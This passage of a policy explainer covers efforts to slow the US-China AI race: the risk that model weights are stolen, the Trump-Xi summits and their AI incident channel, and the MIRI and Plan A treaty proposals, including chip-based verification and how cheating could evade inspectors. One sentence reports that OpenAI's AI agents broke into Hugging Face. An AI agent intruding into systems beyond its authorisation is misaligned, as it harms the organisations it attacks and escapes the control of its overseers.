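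A rival could erase the US lead at once by stealing a model, because it would get the results of the training without paying for it. In 2024, companies had a worse public record on protecting model weights than on any of their other White House commitments. If their security is still poor, even racing may not keep the US ahead. A slowdown would give companies time to improve their security, and Anthropic is using its six-week delay partly to do so.

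### What does China want?

Beijing dismissed the September calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar reports. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that fearmongering, confrontation and "malicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Amodei had given Beijing a reason to take offence by also warning in his essay that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world. Guo rejected that kind of rivalry but did not say whether China would accept a joint slowdown.

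President Xi Jinping has been more receptive to cooperation on safety. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that he told Trump at their November meeting that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". Neither source mentions a limit on how fast China develops AI, and "human control" could mean anything from a rule about weapons to a ban on self-improving systems.

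### What have the two governments agreed?

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The May talks on AI ended with nothing signed, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

The September summit produced two written commitments. The US fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. It also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel.

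A channel for the US and China to tell each other about AI incidents could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, the US could explain that it had not ordered an attack. But it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

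The November results are mainly remarks. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports an agreement in principle on guardrails. Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention this. The Shenzhen summit produced no new agreement on advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

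The US and Chinese governments have put nothing in writing that limits the pace of AI. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### A treaty to stop

An international agreement would answer the objection by slowing both countries. The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That limit is a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws, and too low for anyone to train a new frontier model by today's methods.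 The coalition would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to check. People could keep using existing safe systems.

Inspectors would mostly check compliance by tracking chips. Members would move large clusters into monitored data centres, where inspectors could count the chips and verify what they were being used for. This is feasible because frontier training needs a lot of electricity and a great many specialised chips, which only a few companies can make.

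Research would be much harder to monitor, since a few people can develop a better training method with little equipment. Better methods would also let a cheater do more with each chip, so a limit that is safe at first might later be too high. MIRI acknowledges that its agreement would give up the American lead, forgo some benefits of AI, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. Someone whose main fear is China could reject the agreement just because it gives up the lead.

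### A treaty to go slowly

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a less drastic deal called Plan A, which would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The US and China would ban runaway self-improvement but let companies in several countries keep making their models more capable, slowly and under supervision. Life would still change very quickly. In the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

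Plan A also relies on monitoring large data centres, but adds much more openness. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, wants AI companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights", as quoted in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*. Outsiders could then examine the research as well as the chips. But potential cheaters would also learn the best methods, so a secret project would need fewer chips to become dangerous.

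The bigger difficulty may be getting both governments to sign. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Plan A attracts China with access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. The criticism applies even more strongly to MIRI's agreement, under which the US would give up its lead and neither country would get new frontier models in return.

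*What Plan A Cannot Verify* argues that the plan is most likely to fail because of people's conduct, not its technology. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't easily tell whether a government intends to leave the deal once it has caught up.

Under an agreement signed now, inspectors wouldn't need to catch cheating immediately. Suppose both countries are working at half pace and one secretly returns to full pace for three months before inspectors notice. It would gain 1.5 months, much less than the current American lead. But if AI sped the secret project up to five times the normal pace, the country would gain 13.5 months in the same time. Inspections quick enough for an agreement signed now could therefore be far too slow for one signed after AI has taken over most of the research.
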